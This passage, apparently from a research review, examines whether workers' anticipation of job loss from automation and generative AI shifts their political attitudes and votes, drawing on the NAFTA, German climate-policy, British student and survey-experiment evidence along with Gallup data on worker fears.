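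The conflict between Lall's and Padilla's findings is harder to explain, since both study the exposure of occupations in Europe. The choice of index could matter, because "exposed" covers both people whom AI helps and people whom it replaces. Antoniades and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary workers. AI can do everything Bob does. It can do some of what Alice does, but it also creates new tasks that need her. Exposed workers will look content if an index ranks many people like Alice at the top, and angry if it ranks more people like Bob there. A patent shows what an inventor thinks a machine can do, but it is a poor guide to whether the worker will share in the benefits.

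Education could matter even more. AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, and graduates seldom vote for the radical right. In this invented electorate, exposure raises radical-right support by 2 points at each level of education:

| | Less exposed occupations | More exposed occupations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduates' support for the radical right | 6% | 8% |
| Non-graduates' support | 18% | 20% |
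| Graduates as a share of workers | 20% | 80% |
| Average support | 15.6% | 10.4% |

A researcher who ignored education would conclude that exposure lowers support by about 5 points, when controlling for it would show an increase of 2 points. American data contain a real reversal like this. According to *The Politics of AI*, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported using AI frequently in early 2026. The gap shrinks and is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and with further controls for occupation and industry, Republicans use AI more.

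Even a control for education may be too crude, because two graduates can have jobs that demand very different skills. Westerman, Andersson and Lindh (2026), in *Automation risks versus skill requirements*, also used the European Social Survey. They found that people in jobs with higher skill requirements expected fewer economic difficulties, wanted less redistribution and were less inclined to vote for the radical right. After they controlled for those requirements, the expected links between automation risk and the same outcomes generally disappeared. This seriously challenges both Lall's findings and the older ones about automation risk. Lall's exposed workers may be optimistic because they have skilled jobs, whatever AI does, and many of the older findings may reflect low-skilled work rather than automation risk. But if AI raises pay mainly in skilled jobs, skill is part of how AI changes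 votes, and controlling for it removes some of the effect Lall is trying to measure.

The survey dates limit what these results show about generative AI. Padilla uses waves 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, conducted between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A translator interviewed in 2018 might have worried about machine translation, but could hardly have voted in anticipation of ChatGPT. Patents can describe a technology years before workplaces adopt it, so the scores may correctly identify which jobs generative AI would later affect, but they do not show that people in those jobs expected this.

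Padilla's association could instead reflect a reaction to earlier software, or long-standing political differences between occupations. If it was as strong in 2016 as in 2022, long-standing differences would be the more likely explanation. Knotz's survey also ended just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but its questions were about the future and included AI among the threats, so it can at least capture a general expectation of replacement. To detect a reaction to generative AI, researchers need to observe the same kinds of workers before and after that release.

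## Studies that compare when votes moved with when jobs went

Suppose 1,000 people vote in a town, and 20 of them (2%) have lost their jobs since the last election. A radical-right party gains 3 points, which is 30 votes. Even if all 20 switched to it, at least 10 of its new voters still had their jobs. If only five of the 20 switched, which seems more realistic, then 25 of its new voters still had their jobs.

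None of those 25 people lost a job, but they may have been reacting to losses that had already happened rather than fearing they would be next. One may be married to someone the local plant laid off, another may run the café where the night shift used to eat, and a third may be angry about how the company treated people he knows. There is a similar gap between votes and lost jobs in the robot studies by Anelli and colleagues, and it does not prove anticipation there either.

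Dates are more useful than head counts. Suppose the plant's owner announces in March that it will close in two years, and the town votes in September. If the party gains its 30 votes in that election, the closure itself cannot have caused the gain, because everyone still works at the plant.

A clean test of anticipation needs four things: a signal of future job loss with a known date, a measure of who is threatened, votes recorded after the signal but before the loss, and employment data showing that the loss had not begun. Researchers have to measure who is threatened before the signal, since the most frightened workers may leave for other jobs soon after it. The employment data have to cover hiring and hours as well as layoffs, because an owner who plans to close a plant in two years will probably stop hiring and cancel overtime straight away, and the town may be poorer before anyone is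 laid off. Comparing the town with a similar one that has no such plant also helps, because a party that gained votes there may have been gaining everywhere.

None of the robot or AI studies described so far has all four. The closest research is about a trade agreement and about climate policy.

### The NAFTA vote and the jobs that followed

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed most US tariffs on Mexican goods. American voters had plenty of warning. In a televised debate during the 1992 presidential campaign, the independent candidate Ross Perot predicted "a giant sucking sound" as jobs moved to Mexico, and he later won 19% of the vote. The winner, Bill Clinton, then pushed for the agreement against the wishes of his Democratic base. Congress approved it in November 1993, and it took effect on 1 January 1994.

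To measure which counties were threatened, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2022), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, combined employment and tariffs from 1990:

Vulnerability of a county = Σⱼ (Lⱼ × RCAⱼ × τⱼ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼ × RCAⱼ)

Lⱼ is the number of workers the county has in industry j, and τⱼ is the US tariff on Mexican goods from that industry. RCAⱼ is Mexico's revealed comparative advantage, which is high if the industry makes up a larger share of Mexico's exports than of other countries' exports. The result is the average tariff protecting the county's workers, with more weight on industries with a higher RCA. For example, an invented county with 1,000 textile workers (RCA 2, tariff 10%) and 1,000 furniture workers (RCA 1, tariff 1%) would score (1,000 × 2 × 10% + 1,000 × 1 × 1%) / 3,000 = 7%. Among actual counties, the average score is 7.7% in the most exposed quarter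 and 0.3% in the least exposed.

The employment data are well suited to a test of timing. Exposed counties did not lose jobs relative to other counties from the mid-1980s to 1993, but began to in 1994. By 2000, the most exposed quarter had lost 4 to 7% of its jobs compared with the least exposed, or about 2 to 3 jobs for every 100 working-age residents.

Employers can anticipate losses too. In the 1990s governments also agreed to end international textile quotas by 2005, which might have led mills to start cutting jobs years early. When Choi and colleagues allow for this in an appendix to the published article, the effect of NAFTA on jobs remains large but is less certain.

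The county votes came too late to test whether voters reacted before jobs were lost. The most exposed counties, many of them in the upper South, had been the most Democratic. They began turning towards the Republicans in the mid-1990s, and by the early 2000s had moved about 5 points further in presidential elections than the least exposed counties. As in the invented town, the lost jobs alone could not explain a shift that large. But the first presidential election after Congress approved NAFTA was in November 1996, almost three years after the job losses began, when people had already seen many of them. The estimated shift is also sensitive to how many graduates a county had in 1990, although most of the Democratic losses remain after Choi and colleagues control for that.

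More direct evidence comes from the American National Election Studies, which interviewed about 750 people in 1992 and again in 1994. At the first interview, before the fight over NAFTA in Congress, respondents said whether they favoured new limits on imports. By the second, about 26% of the group had moved towards the Republicans on a seven-point scale of party identification. Those who had favoured import limits were 8 percentage points more likely than the others to have moved. Their views on abortion, immigration, health reform and gay people in the military do not explain the difference.

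NAFTA had been in force for less than a year at that point. If jobs declined steadily, the most exposed counties had lost only about 1% of their jobs relative to the least exposed. People who wanted import limits lived all over the country, so hardly any of them can have lost work to NAFTA by then. This is good evidence that a policy can change party loyalties before most of its economic effects arrive.

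It is much weaker evidence that people moved because they feared for their own jobs. A retired teacher in a university town may favour import limits with nothing personally at stake. To separate fear from opinion, it would help to know whether people with the same views moved further where more jobs were under threat. The nearest comparison is between regions. The shift was larger in the South, which had more of the threatened industries, but Choi and colleagues note that the South may also have had more conservative social views. Within the panel, the movement was especially strong among people who wanted import limits and also opposed letting gay people serve openly in the military. Trade may have been one of the last reasons such voters had to remain Democrats.

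Anger at Clinton could also explain the early movement. Gavin Wright, a co-author of the research, describes two reactions in an interview with the American Economic Association, *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024). People who were furious about the vote in Congress reacted immediately, and a more gradual reaction followed as the economic damage spread. Organised labour thought it finally had an ally in the White House, and Clinton let it down. A union member in a safe job could feel that betrayal as strongly as a textile worker. Wright also thinks that people came to identify as Republicans only gradually. That is compatible with the panel if many of those who had moved by 1994 had only gone from strong Democrats to weak ones.

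### German workers in polluting jobs

Climate policy gives workers in industries such as steel and chemicals a longer warning before any job losses, because governments set targets decades ahead. In *The Green Transition and Political Polarization Along Occupational Lines*, Heddesheimer, Hilbig and Voeten (2025) studied Germans in "brown" occupations, meaning those, such as sheet-metal work, that are much more common in highly polluting industries than elsewhere.

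The dated event in this study is a change in the AfD's position on climate policy. Germany had promoted renewable energy by law since 2000, and all the mainstream parties supported the transition. The AfD's 2013 election programme did not mention climate change. Its 2016 programme attacked climate science and presented climate policy as a threat to industry and economic freedom. Heddesheimer and colleagues attribute the change mainly to new leaders and a wish to stand apart from the other parties, and they find little sign that voters had asked for it.

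Starting in the same year, 2016, workers in brown jobs in a German household panel became 2 to 6 percentage points more likely than other workers to support the AfD. The party's vote share also rose more in counties with more brown jobs. For every extra percentage point of brown employment in 2013, it rose by a further 0.22 to 0.27 points between 2013 and the elections of 2017 and 2021. Before 2013, when the AfD did not yet exist, support for far-right parties had followed similar trends in counties with many brown jobs and counties with few.

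If two counties have 10,000 voters each and one has 100 more voters in brown jobs, the AfD gains 22 to 27 more votes in that county. The 100 workers supply only two to six of those votes, so their neighbours must have cast the rest. In the panel, people in such counties did move towards the AfD even if they did not work in brown jobs themselves.

Heddesheimer and colleagues find no clear rise in unemployment or fall in wages after 2015 in the German counties where brown jobs were common, although GDP per person did decline. Voters there had much less to react to than the neighbours in the invented town, who might have been responding to layoffs. Workers in brown jobs did lose some income, but only in 2020 and 2021, at least four years after their support for the AfD began to rise. On timing alone, this is better evidence that votes can shift before jobs are lost than anything in the robot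 studies.

But it is not clear that these voters expected to lose their jobs. After 2015, people in brown occupations did not become more worried about their own finances. The AfD also did not gain more among those who had already been anxious about their job security, although an anticipation effect should be strongest in that group. Workers may have expected losses for years but had no party to vote for until 2016. That would explain why their worries did not rise with their support for the AfD, but not why support grew no more among the most worried than among the rest.

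Heddesheimer and colleagues suspect that status mattered more. Campaigners had spent years calling for an end to fossil fuels, and a welder who hears that his industry is dirty may feel looked down on without expecting to lose his job. A vote changed by that feeling would not be evidence of anticipation. People in brown jobs, and people who live where such jobs are common, rate their own social standing lower. This agrees with Kurer's account of routine workers who keep their jobs but feel their occupation is losing status. But the status data come from a small sample in 2016 and 2018, so they cannot show that anyone's sense of their standing fell after the AfD changed course.

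Part of the result may reflect a reaction to refugees, who arrived in Germany in large numbers from 2015, just before the AfD changed its climate policy. Industrial areas might have reacted more strongly than others. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because Germany distributes refugees roughly in proportion to population, and the result holds after controlling for local anti-refugee violence and earlier far-right voting. Still, adding the full set of controls and regional trends reduces the estimate by about 19% for 2017 and 32% for 2021.

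People may instead have been reacting to older job losses. The AfD also gained more in counties where brown employment had fallen furthest between 1998 and 2013. Heddesheimer and colleagues treat this as suggestive, since political trends in those counties may already have been different. If this explanation is right, though, some of the neighbours had seen jobs disappear long before 2016.

### How far trade and climate policy resemble technology

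Governments choose trade agreements and climate targets, so voters can more easily react to them before jobs are lost. NAFTA had a start date and a list of tariffs to be removed, and voters could punish the president for it. The AfD could promise to reverse German climate policy. A bookkeeper who expects software to take over office work has no comparable policy to oppose.

Heddesheimer and colleagues emphasise another difference between climate policy and automation. Climate policy aims to end certain kinds of work, and many of its supporters think that work is harmful. When an employer automates invoicing, the lost jobs are a side effect, and bookkeepers are not stigmatised for their work. If stigma drove German workers towards the AfD, most automation would not produce the same reaction.

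For both reasons, the American and German cases probably overstate how quickly voters would react to a technology that threatened the same number of jobs. German workers had known about climate policy for more than a decade but changed their votes only when a party began to oppose it. This suggests that the threat of automation may also have little effect on votes until a party offers voters a way to oppose it.

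Publicity also seems to matter. About 38% of registered voters watched at least part of a 1993 television debate on NAFTA between Perot and Vice President Al Gore. In 1992 and 1993, and at no other time from the 1980s to 2005, all three big American networks gave substantially more of their evening news to trade, imports and jobs. The later easing of trade with China affected a greater value of imports but received far less coverage. Choi and colleagues cite research finding that the counties most exposed to that change became more likely to vote Democratic. They suspect that NAFTA pushed voters the other way because it received more attention.

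Industrial robots spread one factory at a time and with little national debate, more like Chinese imports than like NAFTA. Generative AI falls somewhere in between, because ChatGPT's release was a famous event with a known date, but it was unclear which jobs would be lost.

### British students before and after ChatGPT

Inglese uses that release as a signal with a known date. The data come from the British Election Study's internet panel, which interviewed people in 29 waves between 2017 and 2024, and the analysis covers people who were students before December 2022. Students suit this test because they had chosen their subjects before anyone could know which degrees ChatGPT might devalue, and most had no graduate job to lose.

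The difficulty lies in how Inglese measures the threat to each of 18 fields of study:

Exposure of a field at time t = average of Σⱼ Pr(occupation j | field, gender) × θⱼ × ΔVⱼₜ

The average is over the students in the field. Pr is the chance that someone with a given degree and gender works in occupation j, and θⱼ is the occupation's AI exposure score. ΔVⱼₜ is the change in vacancies, taken from monthly data on British job advertisements. Inglese interprets higher exposure as worse prospects, which works only if a fall in vacancies counts as positive. Otherwise, a field would score highest when employers wanted more of its graduates.

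The last term makes the formula measure what employers have already done as well as the threat. A languages student who hopes to become a translator might read about ChatGPT and worry, which is anticipation. If she applies for twenty jobs the next summer and finds that half the usual employers have stopped hiring, she has suffered an early loss, but the formula cannot distinguish this from anticipation. Vacancies also change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as interest rates or the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

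In one of two kinds of analysis, Inglese follows each student as the exposure of their field rises and falls with vacancies. Greater exposure is associated with slightly more support for redistribution and a slightly more left-wing self-description on two of three AI indices, but with no clear change in voting for Labour or Reform UK. These models do not control for changes that affected all students at once, so rising prices or an unpopular government could have produced the same pattern.

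The other analysis removes such common changes by comparing students in more and less exposed fields before and after the release. These are the estimated effects of one standard deviation more exposure, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

| Outcome | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support for redistribution (top of scale 5) | +0.026 | +0.004 | +0.022* |
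| Left–right position (0 to 10, higher is further right) | −0.043 | +0.004 | −0.025 |
| Labour vote (percentage points) | −1.2 | +1.0* | +0.3 |
| Reform UK vote (percentage points) | −0.05 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

Even the clearest effect on redistribution is about a fiftieth of one step on the answer scale. The results are also inconsistent. Labour's gain appears only on the index that shows almost no change in attitudes, yet the same index gave the strongest result for redistribution in the other analysis. Counting three further estimates for beliefs about fairness, two of the fifteen results are statistically significant at the 5% level. If there were no effects, fifteen independent tests would produce nearly one such result on average, so two is weak evidence of an effect.

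British students in exposed fields may have become very slightly more supportive of redistribution, but their votes did not clearly change. This does not rule out an anticipation effect. Inglese's design assumes that ChatGPT's consequences were too uncertain for students to have predicted which fields would suffer. If they remained uncertain after the release, many students in exposed fields had no particular expectation to act on.

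A better test would drop the vacancies from the exposure score and use the survey waves from the first few months of 2023, when students had heard of ChatGPT but employers had had little time to change their hiring. It would also ask the same students in each wave how likely they thought they were to find graduate work. Without those answers, a result close to zero could mean that students were not worried, or that they were worried but voted as before.

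### Two accountants at different firms

All these studies assign the same threat to everyone in an occupation, field of study or county, but two accountants may face different threats if one's firm is automating its invoices and the other's still keeps paper files. In *Political Implications of Firm-Level Exposure to Automation*, Kurer and Allardice plan to compare such people in Switzerland. They use online job advertisements to identify firms recruiting for AI, then link those firms to a household panel that records political participation and votes. The University of Zurich's *Firm-level techonological change and formation of political preferences* describes a related project by Valentina Consiglio and Kurer, which also covers demand for government protection. Neither project appears to have published results.

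The design could improve on the British study because job advertisements are dated and may appear before the new system affects existing staff. If the first accountant knew the firm's plans, and their politics changed after the advertisement but before any cut in pay or hours, that would be close to a clean test of the effect of anticipation. But the advertisements in Consiglio and Kurer's project run only from 2012 to 2022, so they end almost exactly when ChatGPT appeared.

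## Experiments that change what people believe about automation

Inglese's data on British students cannot separate worry about ChatGPT from the effects of a fall in hiring, but an experiment can. Researchers give a random half of participants a message about automation, then ask everyone the same questions. Nobody loses a job or pay in the 15 minutes this takes, so any difference between the two groups that is too large to be chance comes from the message.

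These experiments separate the effect of expecting to lose a job from the effect of losing one better than any election data. But a warning about automation changes a worker's vote only if the worker believes it, wants something different from politicians as a result, and still wants it on election day. An experiment that finds no effect may have failed at any of these points, and few experiments on automation include questions about voting.

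### A number for one's own job

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. They first asked the workers how likely they were to lose a job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was about 35%. Graduates put the risk at 32% and people who had not finished high school at 56%, but workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners also put it at nearly 50%.

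Half the sample went straight to questions about policy and politics. The other half first saw the average risk for their occupation next to their own estimate. The screen attributed this average either to expert economists at the University of Oxford or to people in similar jobs, and the label made no clear difference. In both cases the number was an average of other workers' guesses from a May 2020 survey, not a forecast. The experiment is still valid because it only has to change what people believe.

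Golin and Rauh relate the effect to how surprising the number was:

Surprise = risk shown − worker's own estimate

Effect of the message = β + ω × surprise

For support for redistribution, an index of views on taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and a basic income, β is 0.059 standard deviations and ω is 0.221. Suppose a warehouse packer guesses 20% and then sees 45%. The message raises the packer's support by 0.059 + 0.221 × 0.25 = 0.11 standard deviations, which is a small change. A colleague who guessed 70% sees the same 45%, and the predicted change is 0.059 − 0.221 × 0.25, or practically zero. (Golin and Rauh write 0.34 for ω in one passage, but their results table has 0.22. The 0.34 matches a separate estimate for workers who got very bad news.)

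Workers who saw a risk at least 50 points above their own estimate reacted most. They wanted average income tax to be 4 percentage points higher, rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher, and placed themselves about one point further left on a scale from −10 to 10. They did not become more willing to retrain or change occupation.

They also wanted a much larger basic income, more than double on the study's logarithmic measure, but that measure exaggerates changes from zero. It would show the same increase if one in eight of these workers went from wanting no basic income to wanting $500 a month and nobody else changed their mind. Some of the surprises were also odd. At least one worker who saw no risk read that the average for the occupation was 100%, which can hardly be an average over many people.

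Golin and Rauh also asked about the next presidential election. Learning of a higher risk did not clearly move workers towards either party, but it did make them more likely to say they would not vote. The increase was 5.1 points for a surprise of 100 points, or about 1.3 points for the packer. None of the turnout results is statistically significant when they estimate the effects of good and bad news separately, so the evidence that fear of automation reduces turnout is weak.

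The study also casts doubt on surveys that link fear of automation to populism. Workers who were certain they would lose their jobs scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an index of populist and right-leaning attitudes than workers who saw no risk, even after controls for occupation, income and personality. If fear caused that gap, bad news should raise scores on the index. But the study estimates that a surprise of 100 points lowers them by 0.14, and the upper end of the 95% range is a rise of 0.04.

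The same comparison gives a different result for redistribution. The gap between certain and unworried workers is 0.87, and a surprise of 100 points raises support by 0.22. Those figures would agree if workers moved their own estimates about a quarter of the way towards the number they saw. The quarter is a guess, because Golin and Rauh don't list a second question about perceived risk among their outcomes. Applying it to populism would predict a rise of 0.10, which is outside the range. Fear of automation may therefore cause much of the associated demand for redistribution, while its link with populism probably has other causes.

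There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. The index counts both distrust of experts and right-wing views as populist, so the score of a worker who became angrier at elites and more left-wing might not change. Resentment may also take longer to develop than a survey lasts. In Knotz's data, the graduates who felt at risk leaned towards the populist right, and they may have felt at risk for years.

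### Warnings that change beliefs and little else

Other warnings appear to have had less effect. Golin and Rauh describe an earlier study by the political scientist Baobao Zhang (2019), in which information changed workers' beliefs about automation but had no conclusive effect on their policy views. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises a later experiment in which Zhang and Anil Menon tested whether a threat has more effect when it is close.

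In a March 2024 experiment, 2,440 American adults were randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast. If people react to what is about to happen, the 2026 group should have been the most alarmed.

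UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that, of three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more credible than a forecast of upheaval within two years. The forecasts' effects may not differ much, though, since one result can reach statistical significance while a similar one just misses it. Together, the three forecasts increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

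Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are hard to change. Their results may conflict less with Golin and Rauh's than they seem to. If the four groups were equal in size, about 1,830 people read a forecast and 610 did not. A comparison of that size has at least a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations or more. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, the average worker who saw a number became only about 0.06 standard deviations more favourable to redistribution. Menon and Zhang could easily have missed an effect that small.

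The content of the messages may also explain some of the difference. A forecast about software engineers and nurses lets a warehouse packer keep thinking that packing is safe, whereas a risk estimate for packers does not. The forecast may also repeat what people already believe. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought that AI replaces workers' skills and reduces employment and wages. People in that group learn little from reading that experts agree, but could still be surprised by a risk 25 points above their own estimate.

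However, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) note in *Rage Against the Machine?* that Zhang's experiments found no effect on policy preferences, even when the warning was about the respondent's own job. They suspect that people discount what they read on a screen and would react more to the technology itself.

### Using AI and watching it

To test this, in July 2023 Haslberger and colleagues recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% of them never used the program. One group of 504 used ChatGPT for three tasks, and the other 537 did the same tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage.

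Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs or more negative about AI, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted both. Users were no more likely to expect that technology, or a person better at using it, would take their job within five years. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to people like them or in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or want the government to limit it.

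Even so, they became more supportive of government training for anyone who wants to improve their skills, and placed themselves further to the left. They also seemed more supportive of guaranteed jobs and a decent living standard for the unemployed, but the evidence for those two is weaker. Haslberger and colleagues think the participants expected AI to help them and harm others, and wanted the government to look after the others, a concern for society as a whole that social scientists call sociotropic. If they are right, the politics of AI could move left even if no one fears for their own job.

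The explanation is plausible, but it came after the predictions had failed, and some of the results fit it poorly. It is hard to see why concern for others would make using ChatGPT raise men's support for the unemployed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lower women's by about the same amount. The move to the left may also reflect the order of the questions. Participants were asked about their political position straight after the questions on social policy, and those who had just backed more training and more jobs may have felt obliged to sound left-wing. Haslberger and colleagues' own analysis of how the effects are connected supports this reading.

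Watching AI can have a different effect from using it. In an unpublished study, *What If You See It?* (2025), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig showed workers videos of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, performing the most frequent core task of each worker's occupation. The videos raised support for taxing automation and regulating AI but not for ordinary redistribution, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026).

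The example of a translator shows how both experiments could be right. If she uses ChatGPT to polish an email, she finishes sooner and still does the translating herself, so she has little reason to want limits on it. If she watches it translate a contract, it is doing the job that clients pay her for, and she has good reason to want limits.

It is less clear why Anelli and co-authors found no change on redistribution when Golin and Rauh did. Golin and Rauh's index includes a tax on robots, so the two studies do not measure quite the same thing. A video also shows a particular machine as the cause, while a percentage draws attention to the prospect of unemployment. But Haslberger and colleagues cite an experiment in Spain, by Gallego and co-authors, that gave participants information about technological risks. They too became more favourable to slowing technology down and no more favourable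 to compensation, so people can come to want restrictions without being shown the machine.

The British results may soon be out of date. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' warning that perceived risk may rise as AI improves and more firms use it. In July 2023, most participants had little experience of ChatGPT, and the tasks presented it as an assistant. The same experiment with a program that completes all three tasks unaided might frighten people more.

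### Other people's jobs

A worker can also expect mass job losses while feeling personally safe. Battiston and colleagues studied expectations about overall job losses among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Two-thirds of those who read no message expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

The other participants read a statement by an invented politician. An optimistic version promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. A pessimistic version warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. The effects, in percentage points compared with reading nothing, were:

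| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Gives job losses as an argument | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement increased the demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but the 2.7-point increase in Germany was not statistically significant. As in Golin and Rauh's experiment, the statements seem to have had more effect on people they surprised. The pessimistic statement made mainly people who were optimistic about AI more likely to mention job losses, while the optimistic one reduced the demand for intervention only among pessimists.

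At the end of the survey, Battiston and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their own jobs to automation or AI within five years. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups. The pessimistic statement therefore changed what people wanted from politicians without making them noticeably more afraid of losing their own jobs. If this is an anticipation effect, people were anticipating that others would lose work.

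The reaction of older participants supports this. Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign a petition for protecting workers by 7.7 points, compared with less than one point in the whole sample. Many people of that age have no job to lose. Battiston and colleagues examined several subgroups, and some will differ by chance, but this estimate is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

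People can want politicians to act without wanting a particular policy. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education, and by similar amounts. Reading any politician's statement about AI seems to make people say they support more policies. The content mattered more for a tax on robots, where support was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

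Expectations about AI's overall effect on jobs may also affect how people feel about democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom, repeated with 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either replaces human work or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with the development of AI. In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI replaces jobs were also less satisfied with democracy.

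This comparison is between a gloomy story and a hopeful one, so either the gloomy story lowered trust or the hopeful one raised it, or both could have happened. Golin and Rauh's experiment gives some reason to suspect the hopeful story, because good news raised trust in politicians a little and bad news left it unchanged. The difference may also be small. If about 600 people read each story, a gap of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation would be statistically significant.

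Raff, one of the researchers, told the University of Vienna that seeing AI as a replacement for human labour can undermine confidence in the political system as a whole, but the study did not test why. Perhaps people think governments cannot stop automation, a belief that Chugunova and colleagues linked to lower turnout where robots spread. These studies and Golin and Rauh's turnout result suggest that some people respond to automation by withdrawing from politics, though none of the evidence is strong.

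### Saying and signing

Survey answers require no commitment, so Battiston and colleagues also gave participants a small real action to take. Participants could choose one of three petitions, matching the three statements, and at the end of the survey they received a link to sign it publicly on Change.org. About 43% of the sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Of the people who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

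The pessimistic statement changed opinions the most but did not clearly make people more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces mobilization. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, which lowered willingness to sign by 3 to 3.5 points, but not for the pessimistic statement, which did not lower it.

All these effects are on what people said they would do. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any statement changed the number who signed. One explanation for the low total is that the polling company would not allow a link in the middle of the survey, so participants who had said they would sign had to do so afterwards, in public and on another website.

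Signing the petition takes an extra step, but a person who votes at every election can switch parties without additional effort, so we can't infer from the petition that one in fourteen changed opinions becomes a changed vote. Whether that person switches depends on whether automation matters enough to them to outweigh everything else on the ballot. Effort matters more for people who are unsure whether to vote at all, and survey answers are the least reliable guide to what they will do.

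### From a survey to polling day

Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. By then the groups no longer differed detectably in their demand for intervention or in their support for any specific policy. Most of the original effect had probably gone, but a quarter of it could have remained undetected if the groups were about equal in size, with some 750 people each.

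They point out that Donald Trump had won the American election in the meantime and the German government had collapsed. These events could have made people forget a short text about AI, but they cannot by themselves explain why the groups converged, because every group lived through them. About 40% of those who took part again had read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI, so some people who had read no statement in October had come across the same arguments by January.

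All these experiments are hard to use as a guide to elections because they measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard many. Menon and Zhang's control group read no forecast in the survey, but its members had lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT. If that news had already changed their views on policy, it would have done so equally in all four groups, and the experiment could not detect it. An extra warning could therefore have no effect even if the earlier ones had a large effect.

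Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of anticipated automation. Participants read about automation for a few minutes, hear no opposing argument, and answer questions about it immediately afterwards. Voters also hear about prices, immigration and crime, and may find that no candidate offers anything on AI. Repeated exposure to warnings about automation could strengthen or weaken the effect. A packer whose manager mentions robots every month may grow more anxious, or may stop listening if no robots arrive.

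Researchers could test some of this by warning people several times in the months before an election, asking after each warning how large they think the risk to their job is, and checking afterwards who voted. The timing is feasible, since the first survey by Battiston and colleagues closed on 4 November 2024, the day before the American election. Recruiting enough participants would be harder. An experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of one percentage point between two parties that are running level. Each group would be more than three times as large as the number of participants Battiston and colleagues had in three countries combined.

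## Whether fear of AI becomes a voting issue

People in a survey experiment are frightened about AI for a few minutes, but by the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, many American workers had been worried about it for months. They could act on that worry by voting. The midterms can test whether expecting job losses shifts votes only if most of the losses people feared had not yet happened.

### What workers expect

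The polling company Gallup has asked American workers since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Until 2021, between 13% and 17% said they did. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* put the share at 22% in 2023. In September 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported 27%, seven points more than a year earlier. The 2025 figure must therefore have been about 20%, so worry rose after ChatGPT's release, dipped slightly by 2025 and then jumped.

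Far fewer workers think they will probably lose their job. In most waves of another survey by Gallup, 3% to 4% called it very likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Yet Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

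These results are compatible if a large minority of workers give middling answers. Among people who do not use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%, but the group's average is 18%. If the low answers average 2%, the other answers must average about 36%. Someone who gives that answer is seriously worried but would not call the loss very likely.

Even so, 20% is high compared with normal rates of job loss. Hartley and colleagues cite data showing that about 16% of American workers lose a job for any reason in a year, which would be roughly 29% over two years if everyone faced the same risk. The average worker therefore expects AI alone to cause about two-thirds as many job losses as all causes normally do. Workers are probably exaggerating the risk somewhat, since people tend to overrate a danger when a question names it.

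Workers who use AI the most are the most afraid of it. The average estimate is 25% among people who use it in their jobs, and within the same broad occupation, workers who use it ten more hours a week give estimates 3.2 points higher. Fearful users are more likely to use AI for programming and technology design and less likely to use it for writing (34%, compared with 49% of less fearful users). This resembles the contrast between the experiments in which people used ChatGPT as an assistant and those in which they watched AI do the core of their job. It could also be that workers who already feel threatened make more effort to learn the software.

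The survey covered about 25,100 workers in six waves, but the question about job loss went to every respondent only in the last wave, in March 2026. The survey therefore measures fear of job loss well for that month but cannot show how that fear changed among workers as a whole.

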